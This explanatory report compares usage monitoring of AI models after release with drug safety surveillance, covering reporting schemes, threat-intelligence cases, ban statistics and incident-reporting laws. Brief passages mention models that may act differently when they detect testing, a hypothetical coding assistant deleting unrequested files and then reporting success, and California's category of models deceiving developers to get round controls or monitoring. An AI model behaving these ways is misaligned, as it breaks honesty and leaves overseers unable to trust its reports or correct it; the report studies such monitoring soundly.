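# Monitoring AI models in use, compared with drug safety surveillance

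## Watching drugs after approval and AI models after release

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines, especially after they reach the market. Drug regulators have organised it since the 1960s, relying mainly on reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers. The companies that develop AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have a much newer practice with a similar aim, called usage monitoring. After releasing a model, they examine how people use it and how it behaves, partly with automated tools and partly by hand.

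Drugs and AI models need monitoring in use because testing before launch doesn't catch everything. Drugs go through clinical trials, and AI models go through pre-release evaluations, in which the developer or an outside body tests a model's abilities or behaviour.

### What clinical trials miss

Trials are good at showing whether a drug works and which side effects are common. But they are small, short and selective, and each of these limits causes them to miss some harms.

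The standard reference on the size of drug trials before approval is *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common rules for testing. For drugs intended for long-term use in conditions that are not life-threatening, ICH anticipates that about 1,500 people will have taken the drug before approval. It does not expect trials of that size to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients.

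Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, counted the people who had received at least one dose of each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved them between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for medicines against rare diseases. Across all new medicines, the median fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onward, probably in part because more new drugs now target rare diseases or narrow groups of patients. Regulators attached additional pharmacovigilance duties to 82% of the 498 medicines to gather more safety evidence after approval.

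Trials are also short, while a person with high blood pressure may take the same tablets for thirty years. ICH considers 300 to 600 patients enough for six months of treatment and 100 enough for a full year, reasoning that most adverse effects first appear within a few months.

Patients in trials also differ from ordinary patients. Researchers tend to exclude people who are very old, pregnant or ill with something else, because including them makes the results harder to interpret. *Exclusion rates in randomized controlled trials of treatments for physical conditions* (He, Morales and Guthrie, 2020) examined how many ordinary patients the entry rules shut out. Half of the 305 trials excluded more than three-quarters of the people who had the condition, according to the summary in *A Digital Tool for Clinical Evidence–Driven Guideline Development*.

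### Thalidomide and the reporting schemes

Thalidomide made this gap a matter of public policy. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* reports that it was sold in 46 countries and advertised as completely safe until the ban in November 1961. The drug caused malformations in at least 10,000 children worldwide, about 5,000 of them in West Germany, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*.

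In 1961, two doctors warned that thalidomide might cause birth defects. William McBride, in Australia, wrote to *The Lancet* that malformations, which normally affected about 1.5% of babies, had affected up to 20% of those whose mothers took the drug in pregnancy. Widukind Lenz suggested the same link at a paediatric meeting in Germany. Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues (2018) point out in *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* that McBride's letter had every element of a modern report. It was a spontaneous report, meaning an account of a suspected drug harm that a doctor, patient or company sends in on their own initiative rather than as part of a study. It was also a signal, meaning evidence of a new or more frequent harm that is strong enough to justify investigation but does not prove cause. A retrospective study supported the link only in 1973, twelve years after the drug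 was withdrawn.

Governments set out to make such letters routine. In 1964 the United Kingdom introduced the Yellow Card, a form on which doctors (and later patients) could report a suspected reaction. The scheme had received more than 750,000 cards by its fiftieth year, according to *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum*, from the British medicines regulator, the MHRA. The World Health Assembly had called in 1963 for the systematic collection of information on serious reactions, and in 1968 ten countries began pooling their reports in a programme run by the World Health Organization (WHO). More than 170 countries and territories now take part, according to WHO's *Networks*. In May 2026 the Assembly adopted a resolution urging governments to strengthen this monitoring and make more use of digital tools and real-world data, according to WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification*.

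These schemes mostly collect reports of adverse events, which are any harmful occurrences after a person takes a drug, whether or not the drug caused them. If a man has a heart attack two weeks after starting an antidepressant, that is an adverse event, even if forty years of smoking explain it. The definition is deliberately broad because doctors would seldom file reports if they had to prove the cause first.

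Three collections hold most of the reports that researchers work with. The American one, FAERS, covers drugs and biological products and has just become part of a larger system. In March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) opened the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to replace seven separate databases that together took in about 6 million reports a year. FAERS was among the first to move, and the databases for medical devices, human food and tobacco were due to follow by the end of May. The FDA describes FAERS as replaced, but *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026) treats it as the database that still holds the data behind a new display. Researchers will probably keep using the old name for years. On the day of the launch, Lakhan found 32.8 million FAERS reports in the system. About 2.9 million of them involved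 a death, and 38.5% did not give the patient's age.

EudraVigilance, the European Union's equivalent, has operated since 2001. It holds 31.2 million reports covering 17.9 million cases, because one case can produce a first report and several follow-ups, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). VigiBase, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden keeps for WHO, is the largest of the three. *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2025) gives its size as 44 million reports from 160 countries as of January 2026. The three totals can't simply be added together, because the national schemes pass their reports on to VigiBase and the same case can appear in more than one database.

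Few potential drug safety signals are confirmed. In 2025, European Medicines Agency staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail. The agency's expert committee on drug safety assessed 60 confirmed signals that year. The agency's own checks had identified 33 of them, and member states had identified the rest.

The raw counts also don't rank drugs by danger. Humira, an arthritis drug, tops Lakhan's list with 662,612 reports, but that number depends heavily on exposure, meaning how many people have taken the drug and for how long. FAERS has no reliable figure for exposure, so the FDA warns users of its dashboard that they cannot use the reports to calculate how often a harm occurs.

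### From a logged conversation to a changed model

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons to measure AI models after release. A model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, a laboratory test cannot reproduce the variety of real conversations, and some models can detect that they are being tested, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in real use. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can monitor use more directly than a drug company can, because it receives the text of each exchange, while the company learns nothing when a patient takes a tablet at home.

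Suppose someone uses a chatbot to write fake job adverts so they can charge applicants a "registration fee". Stopping this works roughly as follows.

Monitoring an AI model in use starts with logging. The company that hosts the model handles each request and reply and can store them. It may not be free to read them all, because customers expect confidentiality, as Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) observe in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*. The host may still process the data in anonymous form for safety purposes.

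Developers also use automated classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as "possible fraud". No staff could read the conversations of hundreds of millions of users, so software does nearly all the reading. Some classifiers run as the model replies and can block the answer, and others check stored conversations later. A classifier may itself be a large language model instructed to decide whether a conversation contains a given behaviour, in which case it is called a grader.

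A person then reviews what the machines have flagged, because the same advert could come from a swindler, a novelist or a teacher preparing a lesson on scams. Often the reviewer can tell which only from the surrounding conversation. Investigators may also search for related accounts, such as those with the same payment details.

If the company concludes that the fraud is real, it bans the accounts. Drug safety has no equivalent. A regulator can add a warning to a medicine, restrict it or withdraw it, but these measures apply to the product and don't cut off an individual patient's supply.

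Banning one swindler doesn't stop the next, who can open a new account in minutes. So the developer may also change its safeguards by adjusting the classifier, rewriting the model's standing instructions, or training the next version to refuse such requests. It may also turn the case into a new pre-release evaluation. The two fields are most alike when safeguards change, because a changed safeguard, like a changed drug label, affects everyone who uses the product afterwards.

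Publication is the last step, and it does not always happen. Some developers issue threat-intelligence reports, which describe malicious operations they found and stopped on their services. Stein and colleagues wrote in 2024 that companies had little incentive to share such information. These developers decide for themselves what to publish, whereas a drug manufacturer has a legal duty to report.

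### Misuse, misbehaviour and harm to the user

The fake adverts are a case of misuse, in which a person uses the model to harm someone else. People often discuss misuse together with two other problems that need different evidence and remedies.

Some problems found after release are misbehaviour by the model. For example, a coding assistant might delete files it had no instruction to touch and then report that all went well, even though its user asked for nothing wrong. The developer has to find out how often the model does this and correct the model, because banning the user would not fix the problem.

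The other is harm to the user. Someone might take a chatbot's advice to stop a prescribed medicine, or come to rely on it so much that they lose touch with friends. There may be no malicious request to detect and no single reply that looks wrong, and the damage happens offline over weeks. Of the three, this is the closest to an adverse drug event, and logs contain the least information about it.

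The categories overlap. A model that flatters a user's delusion has misbehaved and may also harm the user. They are still worth separating, because success against one is weak evidence of success against the others. A developer could be excellent at catching fraudsters, for example, and know almost nothing about its lonely users.

Drug safety surveillance doesn't need to separate the causes of harm as carefully as AI monitoring does. Since 2012 the European Union has defined an adverse reaction as any "noxious and unintended" response to a medicine, and Fornasier and colleagues note that this covers medication errors, misuse and abuse. A single system can record all of these because the person harmed is usually the one who took the drug. With AI, the person harmed may be a job applicant who has never used the chatbot and doesn't know that a model wrote the job advert.

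Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, and the three problems do not fall neatly into them. Misuse comes under security. Whether a system works as intended belongs to functionality. Harm to the user has no category to itself and would have to find room somewhere between human factors, which concerns how people deal with the system, and large-scale impacts, which concerns human flourishing. (The remaining two are operational reliability and compliance with rules.)

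### Who has made the comparison

The idea of borrowing from drug safety began in medicine. In 2021 Peter Embi, a specialist in medical informatics, proposed the word "algorithmovigilance" for monitoring the adverse effects of algorithms in health care. In *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (2024), Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues chose five drug safety practices that hospitals might copy: continued evaluation after approval, case reports that anyone can file, standard vocabularies, methods for judging cause, and clear information for doctors and patients about known harms.

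Balendran and colleagues adapt the way doctors test whether a drug caused a symptom. Doctors can stop the drug and see whether the symptom goes away, or occasionally give it again and see whether the symptom returns. For a faulty AI system, Balendran and colleagues propose recreating the conditions of the error and running the system again, then removing or replacing its parts one at a time to find which one caused the error. This is easier than in medicine in one respect, because engineers can repeat the test many times without endangering anyone. But they can repeat only what the system did. Balendran and colleagues criticize automatic logs for leaving out the clinical circumstances of an error, and that omission would be a problem for any method that starts from logs.

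There is no evidence yet that these proposals reduce harm, and they are better suited to hospital software than to a general chatbot. Unlike a chatbot, a program that reads retinal scans has one purpose, trained operators and, under most current rules, a fixed version that a regulator has approved.

Stein and colleagues argue that governments know too little about how people use AI and what results from that use. They point to the FDA, which links population-level monitoring of drugs to the observations of individual doctors and can then change a label or remove a product. They want governments to combine three kinds of information: where companies have built models into their products, what people do with those products, and what incidents and wider effects result. The first figures they would request from companies include the number of users and the total volume of use. These figures measure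 exposure, which FAERS lacks and AI developers already have. They acknowledge obstacles, including privacy, cost and trade secrets, and note that when people run a freely downloadable model on their own hardware, there is no large host to collect data. They describe monitoring in other industries as "at least partly effective" and note that accident investigation has sharply cut transport deaths only in high-income countries.

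The most recent of these works is NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Rao and colleagues wrote it for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, drawing on 87 papers and on three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Everyone agreed that monitoring after release is necessary, but Rao and colleagues describe best practices, validated methods and even a shared vocabulary as still "nascent". The participants repeatedly asked for guidance on matters as basic as how to monitor incidents, which drug regulators had begun to work out by 1964.

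### Two questions

The first question is whether usage monitoring serves the same purpose for AI models as pharmacovigilance does for drugs. Usage monitoring provides more data sooner, and the developer knows how much the model is used. But it records conversations rather than injuries, and the company that sells the model also holds the evidence about it.

Drug researchers often rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters because it is available sooner. For example, a trial can show within weeks that a drug lowers blood pressure, but it takes years to show that the drug reduces strokes. A pre-release evaluation of an AI model is a similar surrogate for how the model will behave with real users. For common behaviours, such as inventing a source, a developer can check the surrogate without waiting years. It can use its tests to predict how often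 a new model will invent sources, then release the model and count how often it does. If such predictions are repeatedly accurate, the tests deserve some trust. It is harder to know whether the tests can also be trusted for harms that are too rare to count, or too grave for anyone to accept the first case as data.

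## Case reports, incident databases and the duty to report

No one can judge whether a test predicted a harm unless someone has recorded the harm. Drug safety rules have long specified what such a record must contain and who must submit it. Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers of the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, also publish accounts of individual cases, but each company chooses which cases to publish and in what format.

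### What one case contains

A valid drug case report can fit into one sentence. ICH's rules require an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect drug and an adverse event. "Identifiable" means only that the patient and reporter are real people, so an age or a set of initials is enough for the patient. "A pharmacist reports that a woman of 54 developed a rash after taking drug X" is therefore a valid report. A full report also gives the dose, the dates, any other medicines and the outcome. Companies collect those details later, because the deadline for telling the regulator runs from the day they have the four required elements.

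One report of a rash shows very little, but the regulator can add up reports from fifty pharmacists because the reports all name a drug and an event in the same standard terms.

Threat-intelligence cases are much longer and much harder to combine into totals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) came out on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. One case describes an espionage group that Anthropic labels GTG-20006 and links to Russia. The group used Claude to set up phishing sites, break into email accounts and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software detected one of the group's malicious programs, AI agents rewrote it until the software no longer detected it. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, concentrated in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The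 group also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

Anthropic's account covers all four elements, but in very unequal detail. It names Claude as the suspect product and describes the event at length. It identifies the victims mostly by type of organisation, without naming them. The reporter is Anthropic, which found the activity on its own service. The equivalent for a drug would be a report in which the manufacturer detected, investigated and wrote up a reaction without anyone hearing from the patient.

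Anthropic also tries to judge "uplift", meaning how much more harm an attacker did with its AI than they would have done without it. Its investigators look at the speed, scale and depth of the attack. A doctor can sometimes test whether a drug contributed to a rash by stopping the drug, but investigators cannot rerun an espionage campaign without Claude, so their estimate of uplift remains an informed opinion.

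OpenAI uses a tidier format. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published on 25 August, has separate headings for the actor, the AI activity, the non-AI activity and the impact. The campaign promoted a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute, whose "sovereignty index" flattered Russia. ChatGPT users in Russia generated social media posts that advertised the institute's website. Little of the website's content came from ChatGPT. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some of it under the wrong author's name. Separating AI activity from non-AI activity is good practice because it stops readers from blaming the model for the whole operation.

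OpenAI measures impact with the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence operation has spread. It put the Burke campaign at the lower end of Category Three, meaning that the campaign used several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences. Another case, about false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked, reached only Category One, and most of the posts drew little or no response. A drug report without an adverse event would fail the four-part test, but a threat-intelligence case can run to several pages without an injured party, because the investigators mainly want to know what the operator was trying to do.

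Google also gets evidence from victims through Mandiant, a company it owns that investigates break-ins for the organisations that suffered them. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on those investigations as well as on Gemini, Google's own model, and on separate research. The latest edition, published on 16 November, also covers the misuse of other companies' AI tools, and describes attackers moving from simple prompts to teams of AI agents that work on their own. An investigator who starts from a victim's network can find harm that Google's logs would not show, but may find it hard to tell which model the attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all.

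### Cases chosen because they are notable

Anthropic says that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. They fall into seven areas: hacking, fraud, surveillance, covert propaganda, work on conventional weapons, misuse of biology, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Medical journals select case reports in much the same way. Doctors write up extraordinary reactions, not common ones such as headaches. Readers can learn from such collections what can happen, but not how often it happens.

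The selection also makes it hard to compare models. All but one of the published cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The exception, a distillation case, involved its stronger Fable or Mythos-class models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on the stronger models and points to the safeguards around them. The safeguards may well be the reason, but attackers may also have had less access to those models or hidden their activity better. Hand-picked cases can't distinguish between these explanations.

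Guru, Moix and Klein, who work at Anthropic, studied a larger sample in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). It covered 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each action in a summary of the user's activity to an entry in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques kept by the non-profit MITRE. These entries are the closest equivalent in AI monitoring to the standard terms in a drug report, and they make it possible to count how many users did the same thing. Of the 832 users, 574 had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware. Only 54 had used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one captured machine to others on the same network.

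Guru and colleagues then gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, which combines the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. A traditional formula would multiply these parts, but they add them, because multiplying would give a zero to someone who had written working malware but not yet attacked anyone. Adding makes sense for deciding whom to investigate first, but it means the score isn't a measure of damage. They also warn that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

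Guru and colleagues report that the share of users at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They concede that better detection may have contributed. They also included only accounts with enough detail to match against the catalogue, and an account that Anthropic shut down after two messages leaves little to match. The sample therefore probably leans towards people who got further, and fuller case notes in the second half of the year could have raised the share even if the attackers hadn't changed. Guru and colleagues also conclude that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing, but their sample can't establish that because its size depends on how many accounts the investigators documented well.

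### Why 11.4 million bans don't measure harm

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, or about 63,000 a day. The number of bans is not necessarily the number of cases of harm, or even of attempted harm.

Anthropic bans accounts for breaking its usage policy, its consumer or commercial terms, or its rules on which countries it serves, and the total number of bans doesn't separate these reasons (Anthropic, 2026). A student who uses Claude from an unsupported country for homework help may count as one ban, and so may a member of GTG-20006. One fraudster who opens forty accounts can add forty bans to the total.

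The figure also depends on how well Anthropic detects offenders. A better classifier would increase bans even if nobody behaved any worse, and losing track of a clever group of offenders would reduce them. The company's child-safety figures show how much a count depends on the detection method. In the same six months, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, in which software compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known abuse images. A classifier that looks for new images produced 2,018. Known images may be six times as common among uploads as new ones, or they may just be much easier to recognise.

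Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same period, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or roughly one for every nine or ten appeals. These figures don't show how many of the bans were mistakes, because the error rate could be higher or lower among people who never appealed. Somebody who runs a thousand automated accounts has little reason to appeal, and an innocent user may just move to another chatbot.

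Raw drug reports have the same weakness, as Humira's place at the top of the American list showed. But each report at least records that something bad happened to a person, while a ban records only that the company judged somebody had broken a rule.

### Checking a case from outside

Outsiders can check little of a threat-intelligence report, because the developer keeps the prompts, the account records and much of the evidence for who was behind the operation. Security researchers complained about this in November 2025, when Anthropic described a largely automated espionage campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group. Anthropic's report did not include indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as server addresses, that other organisations can use to search their own networks for the same intruder.

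A more recent example is OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026. Part of it concerns an Iranian campaign that invented seven journalists and offered their articles to online publications. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that OpenAI found nearly 100 such articles at about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers. OpenAI didn't name the outlets, so outsiders can't easily find the articles, and people who read them in good faith won't learn from OpenAI where they came from.

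Developers can answer that they pass intelligence to authorities and industry partners, who may be able to compare it with their own records, although Anthropic says it does this "where appropriate". Guru and colleagues anonymized their data so that nobody could identify the users. A developer can also fairly argue that explaining exactly how it caught one operator would help others avoid detection.

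Some cases do get outside support. In July 2026 Microsoft published its own account of how GTG-20006 took over hotels' guest WiFi and sent malware to people who connected. Anthropic's report on the group also names the group's malicious programs and gives indicators of compromise, so the company has at least partly addressed the previous year's complaint. In the Burke case OpenAI linked to both the institute's articles and the originals, so readers can compare them and have to take OpenAI's word only for what happened inside ChatGPT.

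This kind of support is good evidence that the operations were real. It isn't evidence that the model made a large difference to them, and it can't show how the published cases compare with those the company didn't publish.

### Where incidents drop out

Some public collections of AI harm don't depend on the developers. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, accepts submissions from anyone, usually with news articles as evidence, and its editors decide what to include. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to search the news for AI incidents and group the articles about each one. Like drug safety schemes, both define incidents broadly and include events that nearly caused harm or could have. But their information comes mostly from journalists rather than from the doctors and patients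 who report to drug safety schemes.

Several things have to happen before an ordinary harm is reported. Suppose a woman answers one of the fake job adverts from the earlier example and pays the "registration fee". First she has to realise that the job doesn't exist, as many victims do after a week or two of silence. Then she has to suspect that an AI model wrote the advert. Most cases probably end here, because the text looks like any other advert and she has never used the chatbot. A patient who develops a rash, by contrast, can find the name of the drug on the packet.

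If she does suspect AI, she still has to tell somebody. People who fall for a fraud are often ashamed, and the sum may seem too small to report to the police. An officer who takes her statement will record a fraud but may have no reason to note how the advert was made. A journalist would have to hear of the case and think it worth a story, which is unlikely for a loss of eighty dollars unless hundreds of people lost the same amount or the chatbot belongs to a famous company. The story must mention AI and appear in a language and a publication that the database covers. Finally, an editor or a program has to recognise that the story describes an incident and check whether the database already includes it.

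Each of these steps favours some harms over others. A faked video of a politician gets through easily because it is public, the AI's role is obvious and reporters are interested. A person's gradual dependence on a chatbot may never make the news. The count can also rise while the level of harm stays the same, because after one widely reported case journalists look for similar ones and victims recognise themselves in the coverage. Drug regulators see the same effect in the months after a safety warning.

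Drug reporting also misses most cases, even though patients know what they took and doctors have a form to fill in. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir's systematic review, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), gathered 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had estimated how many reactions occurred, for example by searching patients' records, and compared that number with the reports that reached the official scheme. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. In general practice the median was lower for serious reactions, at 80%, but in hospitals it was 95% even for those.

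The rate of under-reporting varies too widely to support a single multiplier, such as about seventeen reactions for every report. If 82% of reactions go unreported, there are between five and six reactions for each report, and if 98% go unreported, there are fifty. Two drugs with the same number of reports could therefore differ ninefold in the number of people they harm.

The review was possible because researchers could compare the official count with a more thorough one. To do the same for AI, they would need to search carefully for harm in some group of people, including harm the news hadn't covered. Developers' logs could supply some of the data, but the woman with the fake job doesn't appear in any log, and researchers would still have to guess at her loss. The news-based collections still help identify kinds of harm, and a kind that appears repeatedly deserves attention. But they can't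 support a claim that AI harm has doubled, or that one company's model is safer than another's.

### Who must report, to whom and how fast

Drug makers must report adverse events. In the United States, a company has 15 days to tell the FDA after learning of a serious adverse event that isn't on the drug's label. "Serious" covers death, danger to life, a stay in hospital, lasting disability and birth defects. Companies report most other events in periodic batches. The European Union allows 15 days for serious suspected reactions and 90 days for the rest. American doctors don't have to report, which is one cause of the under-reporting that Hazell and Shakir found.

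Until recently, AI developers had no general duty of this kind. California was the first American state to impose one on developers of the most powerful models, through a law called SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. The table compares the main duties.

| Who must report | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug makers in the United States | Serious adverse events missing from the label | FDA | 15 days |
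| Drug makers in the EU | Suspected adverse reactions | EudraVigilance | 15 days if serious, otherwise 90 |
| Frontier developers under California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | State Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, if there is imminent danger | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU | Serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
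| Providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU | Serious incidents | National authority where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest disruptions |

The deadlines look alike, and several are even the same number of days. The events that trigger them are very different.

SB 53, whose text appears in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires frontier developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only very large training runs cross. The first three kinds involve harm. They are theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work) that leads to death or injury; loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury; and harm from a "catastrophic risk",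 which the law defines as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. The fourth kind does not require harm, so reporting it is more like reporting a defect on the production line than an injured patient. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get round its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

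Ordinary harm falls far below these thresholds, whereas a drug maker has to report even one unexpected hospital stay. Someone could use a model to defraud a thousand job applicants without creating a reportable incident. If a user stopped taking her heart medicine on a chatbot's advice and died, that probably wouldn't be reportable either, unless a lawyer could argue that the death counted as loss of control. Most of the operations in Anthropic's September report probably don't qualify, because people were choosing the targets and Anthropic describes data theft rather than deaths.

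According to the code section that CounselStack reproduces, California's minimum report also has four elements: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The report doesn't have to state how many people the incident affected or how widely the model was being used. Members of the public can also report incidents. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's reports is optional.

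The public will see almost none of this information. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The office must publish only an annual summary of anonymous, combined information, and it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If it lists few incidents or none, the high reporting thresholds will be enough to explain that, so it won't be evidence that ordinary users came to no harm.

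*Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 study from the American Enterprise Institute, reports that New York and Illinois have followed California in enacting such laws, all of which include rules on incident reporting. New York's developers will report to the state's financial regulator, while Illinois put its emergency management agency in charge, according to a comparison by the accounting firm KPMG.

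The federal government has tried to stop this patchwork from growing. It has "actively opposed" state regulation of the most powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives proposed a draft bill that would suspend state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). These were only drafts, and in late October AEI still described the three states' laws as the ones that govern these models. If the federal government adopts reporting rules at least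 as strict as those in SB 53, the law allows California to let developers follow the federal rules instead. A developer that chooses this option and breaks the federal rules also violates SB 53.

The European Union's AI Act has separate duties for models and for the systems that companies build with them. Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Act's definition of a serious incident is much closer to the one in drug law than California's is. It includes a single death or serious harm to one person's health, even if the AI system caused it only indirectly, and any breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights.

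The Act gives these providers no deadline in days. A voluntary Code of Practice does: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that neither this code nor the Commission's guidelines bind companies or courts. However, the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines and, for signatories, on whether they keep to the code. The institute also supports the Commission's decision to count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, because reporting is partly meant to reduce the gap between what developers and regulators know.

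High-risk systems, such as programs that judge whether a person should get a loan, come under other articles of the Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley reported. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems inside products such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The duty to report incidents under these articles applies only to high-risk systems, so it is presumably delayed as well. The provisions on general-purpose models stayed on schedule, as Pearce, a lawyer at K&L Gates, confirms. The company behind a chatbot therefore already has to report a serious incident in Europe.

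### Who holds the evidence

A drug company can add to a report after sending it to the FDA, but it can't withdraw the report to protect sales. Lakhan could count the deaths in the American database on the day of its relaunch without asking any manufacturer. A doctor who distrusts the company can report directly to the regulator, and the regulator can compare all the drugs of one type, whoever makes them.

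This independence is limited because most American reports reach the FDA through the manufacturers, who hear of the event first and write the description. The reports also lack detail, and many omit the patient's age. A regulator who wants to know what else the patient was taking often has to ask the company to find out.

An AI developer has the whole conversation and often the weeks of conversations before it. It can also calculate rates from its full logs, which no drug regulator can do from reports. But the developer decides which cases outsiders see. Nobody outside Anthropic can draw a different sample of banned accounts and check whether it also shows the rise from 33% to 56%.

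A developer's choice of which cases to publish can mislead even if every published word is true. Threat-intelligence reports show the company catching spies and swindlers. A case in which the model gave dangerous advice to a well-meaning user is less flattering and may lead to a lawsuit, so companies are probably less keen to publish it. Still, Anthropic went well beyond what SB 53 requires when it described how criminals and spies had used its product, and it admitted that the cases weren't typical. The public learns from such reports but has no right to further ones.

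SB 53 reduces this dependence in a few places. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It also protects certain employees who give the authorities evidence that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Both provisions concern catastrophic risk, so they do little for the AI equivalents of the ordinary cases that make up most of drug safety.

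Giving a regulator the logs would go too far for most people, since users tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. A more modest arrangement, modeled on drug safety, would let the developer keep the logs but require it to send a short report, in a fixed format, on every confirmed case above a threshold much lower than California's. This would stop the developer from choosing which cases to report, without exposing everyone's conversations. Somebody would still need to check how hard the developer looks for incidents, because California's 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers one, and a developer that runs fewer classifiers will discover fewer incidents.

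## Measuring how often a harm occurs

Even a complete set of case reports would not show how often a harm occurs. To calculate a rate, an analyst must divide the number of cases by exposure, meaning how much the drug or model was used. Drug reporting schemes don't record exposure. AI developers know it, at least for the use they monitor, which may be their biggest advantage over drug regulators.

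### Comparing reports with other reports

Analysts of spontaneous reports work around the missing denominator by comparing proportions. Their basic tool is the proportional reporting ratio, which is the share of one drug's reports that mention a particular harm divided by the share of all other drugs' reports that mention the same harm.

Suppose a database holds 200 reports about a new painkiller, and 20 of them (10%) describe liver injury. It also holds 100,000 reports about all other drugs, and 1,000 of those (1%) describe liver injury. The ratio of these percentages is 10. A common rule of thumb is to look more closely when the ratio is at least 2, at least three reports about the drug describe the harm, and a statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation. Software can repeat the calculation for every pairing of drug and harm in the database, so analysts can find signals nobody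 suspected.

The calculation leaves out the number of patients who took the painkiller, so a ratio of 10 does not mean that the drug makes liver injury ten times as likely. The 20 reports amount to one injury per 100 patients if 2,000 people took it and one per million if 20 million did, but the ratio is 10 in either case.

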